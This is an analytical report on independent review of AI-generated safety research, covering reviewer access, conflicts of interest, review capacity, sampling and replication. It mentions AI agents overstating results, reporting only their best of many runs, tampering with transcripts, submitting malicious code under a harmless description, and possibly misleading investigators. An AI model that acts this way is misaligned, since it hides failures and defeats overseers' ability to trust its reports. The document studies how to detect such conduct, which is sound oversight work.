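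Letting a developer choose which employees outside reviewers can interview harms a review of research more than a test of a model's behaviour, because the developer will probably list the people who ran the work and believe in it. A researcher who argued that the benchmark was flawed, or who had changed teams before the paper came out, might know more about the work's problems. Slack messages could reveal that disagreement without an interview. They also contain personal and commercial information, so a developer could reasonably let reviewers search only the channels for a particular project.

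Secrecy is a weak reason to let reviewers talk only to a list of approved staff. Employees who aren't on the list are no more likely to hold secrets than those who are, and the reviewer has already agreed to rules about what information can leave the company. A better reason is that informal conversations can stray into matters outside the review. Anthropic addresses that problem by naming forbidden subjects rather than permitted people, which restricts the reviewer less.

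Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an employee mentioned that agents ran an experiment 60 times and reported the best result, Apollo could use the full experiment logs to count the runs itself and publish the number. Without the logs or OpenAI's confirmation, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule would therefore do little harm if Apollo had complete records, but would otherwise make interviews much less useful.

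METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what a research reviewer needs, but it matches that of the company's risk assessors. If the alignment teams give those assessors only polished results, METR also gets an incomplete picture. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the access of a senior alignment researcher. This is a better benchmark for AI-generated research because it would presumably include the agents' code, prompts and failed runs. The ban on architecture details matters less because reviewers can check most alignment experiments without them, though they might need them if a new design made it easier for a model to hide its reasoning.

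Redactions are harder to accept in a review of research than in a test of a released model. Other people can try a public model that a reviewer says gives dangerous answers, but if a reviewer reports that agents discarded 59 runs, nobody else can look at them. Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo can explain how the removal affects readers' ability to assess the finding. The terms for the Hugging Face investigation let OpenAI redact more, covering any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

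A reviewer who has read the unredacted original can partly make up for what the public can't see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). A reviewer of AI-generated research could do the same with the experiment logs, and publish at least how many runs there were, how many the developer reported, and whether the unreported runs would change the conclusion.

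## How independent are reviewers who rely on developers' money, models and compute?

A reviewer who has read every log can still go easy on the developer. Outside reviewers may depend on a developer for money, access, tools and future jobs. Here, a reviewer is independent if their income, access and career prospects don't change with the verdict and their tools don't repeat the developer's mistakes.

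A reviewer's ties to a developer can bias her findings even if she is honest. Suppose she reads a study in which the developer's agents overstate their results. If she hopes the developer will renew her contract, she might describe the problem as a limitation instead of an error. If she needs the developer to give her access again next quarter, she might save her objections for a more serious problem. If she uses the developer's model to look for mistakes, she might miss this one. And if she used to work on the team that designed the study, its reasoning might look normal to her.

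### Who pays the reviewers

METR is funded mostly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the EU AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from their employees. METR's founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for evaluations, research and engineering.

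Some critics think company money reaches METR indirectly. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports a claim by the Substack author Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund charities that support METR. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz said his shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the charities, said it had not received the shares. METR's published donor list names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the other charity, but the list is incomplete.

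Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader version of the argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement around BP and Shell. A donor two steps removed from METR probably has little influence over the wording of a risk report. But donors do influence which evaluators exist, and they tend to choose people who see AI risk as they do. That could narrow the range of assumptions among outside reviewers even if no donor reads a draft.

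Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has a much more direct tie to Anthropic, which pays for its work as an embedded evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". It says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

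Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. An evaluator at Faculty who found a serious flaw in Anthropic's safety research would cast doubt on something those colleagues sell. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will assess other developers too. Doing business with several developers gives Accenture less reason to favour one of them, but more reason to be lenient with all of them.

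On the day Anthropic announced the Faculty deal, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture's partnership is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on commercial ties.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, has ties to two developers. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of a company that assesses OpenAI. The Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not prohibit it. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The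 refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a start-up that may later be for sale has reason to stay on good terms with possible buyers.

OpenAI will supply the tools and compute that Apollo Research needs for its tests, but the terms Mowshowitz quotes don't mention a fee. ITPro describes what Transluce will examine, but not who pays for the work.

| Reviewer | Who pays | Models and compute | Other ties to developers |
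|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, including the UK institute; small EU contract | Free access and tokens from several developers | Former developer staff; office shared with some current staff |
| Apollo Research | Unclear | OpenAI supplies tools and compute for its assessment | Unclear |
| Transluce | Unclear | OpenAI provides the models it assesses | Co-author of one report had consulted for OpenAI |
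| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic in 2025; OpenAI terms unclear | Own platform, used on OpenAI's models | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic, directly | Employee-like access at Anthropic | Accenture has commercial partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI |

### What METR said about its working relationships

METR gets no fee from developers, but it can't do much of its work unless they give it access. METR was unusually open about this dependence in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers. It said that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the assessment and smaller judgement calls.

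METR let companies leave its assessment without public disclosure at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. A company could therefore have dropped out because it disliked where the assessment was heading. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

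Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but it becomes a problem if reviewers are stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Suppose a reviewer has ten good and ten bad observations about a company, all equally uncertain. If she keeps the ten good ones and drops eight of the bad ones, every sentence in her report may be true, but the company will look much better than the evidence suggests. METR's statement mentions only the unflattering claims, so it's hard to judge whether METR was stricter with them.

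The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This describes METR's position fairly but goes too far as a prediction of its behavior, since METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May and November despite its dependence on access. It is much harder to know what METR might have published if its access had been guaranteed.

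### Careers and friendships

Most people who can evaluate frontier AI have worked at a frontier developer or could easily get a job at one. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, one of whom had just arrived from Anthropic. METR's founder wrote that METR has to compete directly with developers for talent, because assessing the developers' safety arguments requires people who follow frontier safety research closely.

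One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosures. AEF-1's checklist would not have revealed this, because the relevant question covers only staff who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. It also excludes people who have just left. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited a former OpenAI employee, but the report's checklist does not mention that recent job. Medical and scientific journals usually cover a longer period, and *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

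Friendships are harder to write rules about. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that many METR staff would have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

Trusting people they know is probably a more common problem among evaluators than softening findings in the hope of a job offer, which few are likely to do. In its 2025 review, METR had to take many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and an evaluator who has worked with the people making such claims may feel less need to ask for evidence. But a former employee knows which logs exist and which internal tests people at the company privately distrust, so excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would make reviews worse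 in some ways.

### Checking a model's research with the same model

A reviewer who wants to know whether Claude is deceptive has to test Claude, but she doesn't have to use Claude to read the code behind a study, search its transcripts or write her own test software. Claude is still a tempting choice for these tasks because it is very capable and Anthropic may be providing it for free.

A model may fail to notice its own mistakes when it is used to review its own work. In the earlier example, an agent saved a test for scheming under a file name that gave the test away. If the reviewer asks the same model to look for flaws in the code, it may miss this one because it has already treated the name as harmless. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from one company overlap in their errors, and the overlap is presumably larger when the same model writes and reviews the work.

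The reviewer's own software can also repeat the mistake. If she writes her test with the developer's model, the test may leave out the same case that the original study left out, and the two results will agree.

A shared model is even less useful for judging whether that model can be trusted. If it were hiding its intentions, its reassuring review of research on its own honesty would be very weak evidence. The developer also controls the service and could, in principle, see what the reviewer asks, replace the model with a newer version halfway through the review, or withdraw access.

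Using a rival company's model would avoid some of this, but more accurate models tend to make the same errors, even when different companies built them. Secrecy is the more immediate obstacle, because a reviewer who used GPT to check an unpublished Anthropic study would have to send Anthropic's code and transcripts to OpenAI's servers, which Anthropic would be unlikely to accept.

A reviewer can keep the developer's material confidential by running an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on a machine inside the developer's building. The developer can't withdraw the model, and its version stays the same, so someone else can repeat the review later. But the reviewer needs graphics processors to run it, and if she borrows them from the developer, she depends on the developer for compute instead of for the model.

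The bigger drawback of open models is ability, since the best ones generally trail the best closed models. Suppose a developer's agents produce 100 flawed studies, and its own model finds 70 of the flaws during internal review. An outsider who runs the same model again might find only three of the remaining 30. A weaker open model that finds half of all flaws would find 15 of the 30 if it did equally well on those as on the rest. It would probably find fewer, because the flaws that a strong model missed are likely to be difficult ones. If it found only two, it would be less useful than the developer's model despite being more independent.

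Until someone tests several models on flaws that the developer's model missed, the developer's model seems best suited to tasks whose results the reviewer can easily check, such as counting how many times agents ran an experiment. A human expert or a different model, even a weaker one, is probably better for judging whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

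The best evidence on how to make paid reviewers more honest comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial of a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

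The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checking. In the second year, they tied part of the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

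The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

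The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This is modest compared with the differences between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to AI. Many auditors in Gujarat were reporting false numbers, and there is no evidence that METR or the other reviewers do anything similar. Any bias in their reviews is more likely to be a softened sentence or a question they didn't ask, which would leave less misreporting to remove and make it harder to detect.

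### Which remedies would carry over to AI

Under a levy modelled on Gujarat's central payment, developers would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on compute, and a separate body would pay the reviewers. This would matter most for Faculty, because Anthropic could no longer use fees to reward or punish it. It would do little to reduce METR's dependence on developers for access. The Forum's letter calls for funding that continues even when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions, and a levy would provide that only if developers couldn't leave the fund or control its decisions.

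Gujarat's accuracy bonus would not break the Forum's rule against payments that depend on the outcome, since it rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement, whatever the result. But it would be a poor fit for much safety research. If two reviewers are judging whether a test measures deception, a bonus for agreement would encourage each to guess what the other will think.

Assignment by a third party would stop developers from picking reviewers they expect to be friendly. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for the same reason. Random assignment suits Gujarat better than AI, because the auditors there all measured the same few pollutants, while reviewers such as Goodfire and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, are not interchangeable. A public body could still choose a suitable reviewer for each job and rotate reviewers over time. This would work only if developers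 were required to give the reviewer access, as Gujarat's plants were, whereas the companies in METR's pilot could withdraw.

Second reviews, the equivalent of back-checks, look like the most promising remedy to borrow, and they don't require a new law. Suppose a reviewer looks at 30 AI-generated studies and is too lenient about five. If another team reviews six of the 30, chosen at random, it has about a 70% chance of drawing at least one of the five. The reviewer would also know in advance that someone might check the work, which may matter more than the errors the second team finds.

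Back-checks work best on questions with a clear answer, such as whether the code ran as described. On matters of judgement, two honest teams may disagree, and it helps to publish the disagreement, as the Forum's signatories recommend. The second team also needs different backers. The UK institute, otherwise an obvious candidate to check METR's work, is one of METR's donors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a permanent "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US body that inspects accounting firms.

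Central payment would achieve little without bans on side business, which were not part of the Gujarat trial. If a fund paid Faculty's fee while Accenture kept earning money from Claude, most of the conflict would remain. After the Enron scandal, the US barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A similar rule would make Accenture choose between selling a developer's models and assessing them.

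Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods to stop people from moving straight from a developer to a team that reviews it, or the other way round. The trial provides no evidence on these periods either. They are most clearly justified for people leaving a reviewer, because an evaluator who can't accept a job at Anthropic for a year has less reason to think about one during the review.

### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the reviews?

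The strongest counterargument is that very few people can do the work. METR's chief executive told Business Insider that the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Xataka reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. If more money doesn't quickly produce more reviewers, a levy won't either. A regulator that disqualified anyone with free tokens, investment from a developer, a side business or recent experience at a developer would exclude METR, Goodfire and Faculty.

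The remedies differ a lot in how many people they would exclude. Paying reviewers from a common fund excludes nobody. A ban on side business would affect large consulting firms much more than small nonprofits. Cooling-off periods for new recruits have the largest downside, because they exclude the people who know the developer best while their knowledge is fresh.

Medicine has a less restrictive alternative to excluding people. Bak-Coleman describes an American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rule that lets experts with a relevant financial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. METR could apply a similar rule to a recent recruit from Anthropic. She could explain how Anthropic's agents store their logs and suggest where to look, while colleagues who haven't worked there decide what the evidence shows. This would be difficult for a team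 of three, but METR is large enough to try it.

Evaluators could disclose any job talks, consulting or employment with a developer over the past four years. The Forum could add questions about these ties to its checklist without making any reviewer ineligible.

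## Can outside review keep pace with automated research?

Even independent reviewers can read only a limited amount each week, and the outside teams are small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, Apollo Research will have six inside OpenAI, and only three people investigated the Hugging Face attack. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform, or 5,000 for each member of METR's team. Most of those agents were probably not doing safety research, so the ratio overstates the problem. But careful outside work is slow. METR's November estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress answered roughly one question and took the equivalent of two and a half people 11 weeks.

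Suppose a developer's agents produce 400 safety results a month and an outside team of six checks 40 of them, or 10%, spending about three person-days on each. If the agents' output doubles every four months, a year later they produce 3,200 results a month, and the same 40 checks cover 1.25%. The team would need 48 people to get back to 10%.

The four-month doubling time is an assumption, and real growth may be slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of code changes at one software company roughly tripled between early 2025 and April 2026. The same growth would turn 400 results a month into about 1,240 and reduce the team's coverage to about 3%.

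### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In the Hugging Face investigation, outside reviewers had six days and received more evidence than they could read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the cybersecurity test that led to the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If the average transcript had three million tokens, one person reading full-time would need nearly a century to finish them all.

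They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly.

Some of the agents' analysis was wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A scan for transcripts that agents had tampered with found 96, but missed the tampering by the agent that had started the message board. The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. When one of the attackers submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

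Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. METR thought that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. It also thought that without AI, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available.

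The investigators tried to spot-check the agents' work, but a message or a snippet of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. This led to at least one mistake, when they took "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. METR also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, had misled them, though they didn't catch it lying. More spot-checking would not have fixed this problem.

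More time changed what the reviewers found. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received a much broader set, and they significantly expanded and revised the report. Just before the first visit, METR had said that fully investigating such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

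Investigating an attack is different from reviewing a study, but both involve working through long transcripts. A reviewer checking whether agents reported their experiments honestly would have far more than 1,300 to read.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

Mathematics should be one of the easier subjects for outsiders to check, because experts nearly always eventually agree on whether a proof is correct. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of mathematical results, produced largely by a model it had not released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that pace, the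 model would have taken under seven weeks to work through all 372 groups one at a time, whereas mathematicians often need months or years to accept one major result.

Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. If OpenAI's account is right, it published the manuscripts before it had finished checking them.

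The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That is a minimum for the error rate, because mathematicians are still checking the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that no computer has checked, which make up more than half.

Seven weeks after the release, checking was still very uneven. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had not yet passed verification. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose own work the result simplifies, said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Researchers had reportedly taken about a week to verify a proof of the even more famous Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician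 announced in November. That report is thin, but it is plausible that experts set aside other work to check a handful of results while the other few hundred wait.

Poorly written papers take longer to review. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the manuscripts were AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Others were more positive, and one mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than he expected from AI.

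Earlier models had caused similar trouble in First Proof, a test that gave AI systems research-level problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says the models together solved "maybe eight" of the problems in the first round, but also wrote thousands of pages of garbage. In some of it, the crucial mistake was deep in a tedious calculation. A reviewer has to read the garbage too, because it looks like the good proofs.

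### What happened when one company's reviewers fell behind

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their code output within a year by using AI. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them.

By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

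The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers' capacity for careful review seems to have stayed fixed as the number of changes grew.

The company's code doesn't seem to have become much worse, though. Developers didn't undo a larger share of the changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures would miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unusually good conditions for adopting AI.

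This may not mean that people can safely review less AI-generated safety research. Bad code tends to break something, so somebody notices and removes it, but a wrong conclusion about whether a model is scheming may not break anything until the company relies on it. The study also shows that the share of work "reviewed" is a poor measure of review. An outside team could go from signing off on 40 studies a month to 80 without reading any more carefully than the engineers did, so it would be worth publishing how many of its reviews led to a substantive comment.

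### What a random sample can and can't show

Reviewers who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of the results are bad, and a reviewer who checks a bad result recognises the problem with probability *d*. Each check then has a chance of *p* × *d* of turning up a bad result that she recognises. If she wants to be confident to a level *c* of finding at least one, she needs to check this many results, rounded up:

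n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p × d)

If 5% of the results are bad and a reviewer recognises every bad one she checks, she needs to check 59 randomly chosen results (ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), rounded up) to be 95% sure of finding at least one. If she recognises only half of the bad ones, she needs to check 119.

| Share of results that are bad | She recognises all | She recognises half | She recognises a fifth |
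|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of results, so 59 checks reveal as much about 32,000 results as about 3,200, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. The team of six could do 59 checks in about six weeks, however fast the developer's output grew. This is the best reason to think a small outside team could keep up.

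While overloaded, the METR investigators used sampling to check whether OpenAI had given them transcripts for nearly all the agents involved. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The sampling worked because they were drawing from the full list of messages, and because each message either matched a transcript or didn't.

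Checking a sample of results can show whether a body of work is reliable, but it will miss most of the individual results that are wrong. If 5% of 3,200 results are wrong, a reviewer who checks 59 will find about three of the 160. If she finds no errors in the 59, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the results contain errors she would recognise. More than a hundred could still be wrong, and a developer could be relying on any of them.

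The figure of 119 also depends on the reviewer having an independent 50% chance of recognising each bad result. That's reasonable if the errors are a mixture of bugs, leaked data and bad statistics. But suppose all the bad results rest on the same mistaken theory, and there is a 50% chance that the reviewer would question it. If she wouldn't, she will pass all of them, so even checking every result would give her only a 50% chance of noticing the error. And if nobody would recognise the error, *d* is zero and no number of checks is enough.

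### Checking only the results that matter

A developer might produce 3,200 results in a month and use 60 of them to argue that its next model is safe. An outside team that checked only those 60 would finish in six weeks. Most of the other results don't need outside review, because errors in them would have little effect.

The difficulty is knowing which results matter. In a small example, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. A safety case could cite a study without mentioning the earlier study that supplied its main test, so reviewers would need a list of what each result depends on. OpenAI says it will describe the dependencies between proofs better in future releases. For experiments, the developer's agents could presumably record the data, code and earlier findings they use.

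The 60 cited results will also tend to be the reassuring ones. If agents ran a study that suggested the model was deceptive and the developer decided the study was flawed, the safety case might not mention it. So the team should also check some results that the developer didn't use, including any that are less reassuring. With 40 checks a month, it might use 30 for the cited results and 10 for a random sample of the rest. Checking the 60 would then take two months instead of six weeks.

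### Machine-checked proofs

Computers already do some of the checking in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes each step as code and the computer rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A reviewer who trusts Lean can skip the proof itself, however long, and check only whether the theorem's statement and definitions mean what the author claims.

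Formal verification is also quick. OpenAI said its model needed about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with all ten results formalised in Lean. But only about 42% of the main results in its October release had a Lean proof, so formal checking did not keep pace with output even inside the company.

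The Navier–Stokes proof also shows that running Lean code can't reveal whether it matches the accompanying paper. The code ran without errors, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

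In another case, five physicists spent about a month reviewing a 1,147-page OpenAI manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, says the group's published assessments of the central claim are mostly checks that the Lean code matches the claims in words. It calls the assessments of two other parts "highly incomplete". The blogger objects mainly to the claims themselves. OpenAI described one construction as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, but according to the post it leaves out the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. The description could therefore be misleading even if the proof is valid.

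Alignment research has few theorems to prove, so Lean would help with only a little of it. Computers could still take over some of what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks. A script could rerun an analysis from the raw data, confirm that the numbers in the write-up match the logs, and search the training data for benchmark answers. Reviewers would then have more time to consider what the experiment means, much as mathematicians can focus on what a theorem means when they trust the steps of its proof.

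### AI reviewers with human spot checks

AI reviewers are the obvious way to read 3,200 studies a month, but there is little evidence on how many errors they catch. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used a language model to look for errors in published AI papers, reported that only a few studies had tested whether models could detect errors, while most work on AI reviewers had looked at how well they assess a paper as a whole. The scientists in the 2026 study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues rated an AI reviewer's criticisms above those of the best human reviewer of each paper. That is encouraging, but the ratings measured the quality of its criticisms, not how many flaws it missed. METR's experience with its analysis agents is less encouraging, though its material was much messier than a finished paper.

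An unreliable AI reviewer can still be very useful for deciding which results people should check. Suppose 160 of 3,200 results are bad, and the AI flags 320 results, of which 96 are bad. If the outside team checks 40 of the flagged results, it will find about 12 bad ones, compared with about two if it picked 40 results at random.

But the AI missed the other 64 bad results, which make up about 2% of the 2,880 results it didn't flag and that nobody plans to read. To be 95% sure of finding even one, the team would have to check 134 unflagged results, which would take more than three months, assuming it recognised every bad result it saw. It should still check some, because otherwise it will never find out how often the AI misses bad results. It can't assume that a second AI would find them, since different models miss many of the same things.

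The difficulty of a spot check also depends on what the AI provides. METR's agents produced long reports, and checking one claim meant reconstructing the story behind it. If a reviewer's AI instead reported that a particular line of code loads the test questions into the training data, a person could confirm it in a few minutes. An outside team could ask its AI to report only problems it can locate this precisely. That would reduce false alarms but also exclude criticisms such as "this benchmark doesn't measure honesty", which a human would still have to think of.

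### Making the developer do more of the work

OpenAI's model took about three hours to produce an average mathematical result, which people may need weeks to understand. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, criticised the company for publishing hundreds of machine-written texts before people had verified them. OpenAI promises clearer explanations and citations in future, and is planning workshops to help people understand the results.

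A safety institute or regulator could require developers to submit AI-generated safety research in a form that outsiders can check quickly. For an experiment, the developer might submit code that reruns the analysis with one command, a plan that the agents froze before they saw any results, and a log of every run, including the failures. Each claim in the write-up would link to the runs that support it. Much of this would add little work for the developer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents already wrote frozen mini-papers, and software logged the score of every method.

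Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because that is how open science works. Failures matter more in safety research, because a reviewer can't judge a training method without knowing about the model's other attempts, as a mathematician can with a proof.

A required format can make weak research look more trustworthy by presenting it neatly, and agents that learn what reviewers check will get good at passing those checks. The format would also suit experiments better than conceptual arguments, which don't produce logs. Developers might then favour evidence that is easy to submit, even where a careful argument would reveal more about the risk.

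The most useful rule might be to let an overall safety assessment count only results that reviewers had checked or could check quickly. A developer would then gain nothing by submitting 3,200 results instead of 60, and it would have a reason to choose its 60 carefully and explain them well. The developer might have to wait for the reviewers, which could delay a release, but growth in its agents' output would no longer by itself make the reviewers' job harder.

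## Could outsiders rerun the experiments themselves, and with what computing power?

Outsiders who can't read everything could try to replicate the most important results. They could reanalyse the developer's logs, rerun its code on the same model, repeat the study on an open-weight model, or test the claim with their own experiment.

### What each kind of replication can show

Reanalysing logs takes almost no computing power. A reviewer needs the score of every run, including the failures, to redo the statistics and look for other explanations of a pattern. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, the agents' more complex methods scored higher, but the agents tended to propose both their more complex and their better methods late in a run. Among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. The paper points this out, and an outsider with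 the logs could have found it without training any models. She couldn't learn from the logs whether the scores themselves were right.

To rerun the code, an outside reviewer also needs the data, the model and some graphics processors (GPUs). Running it several times shows whether the code produces the reported number and how much luck contributed to it. The new runs aren't selected for high scores, so their average is a fairer estimate than the top score out of 150 attempts.

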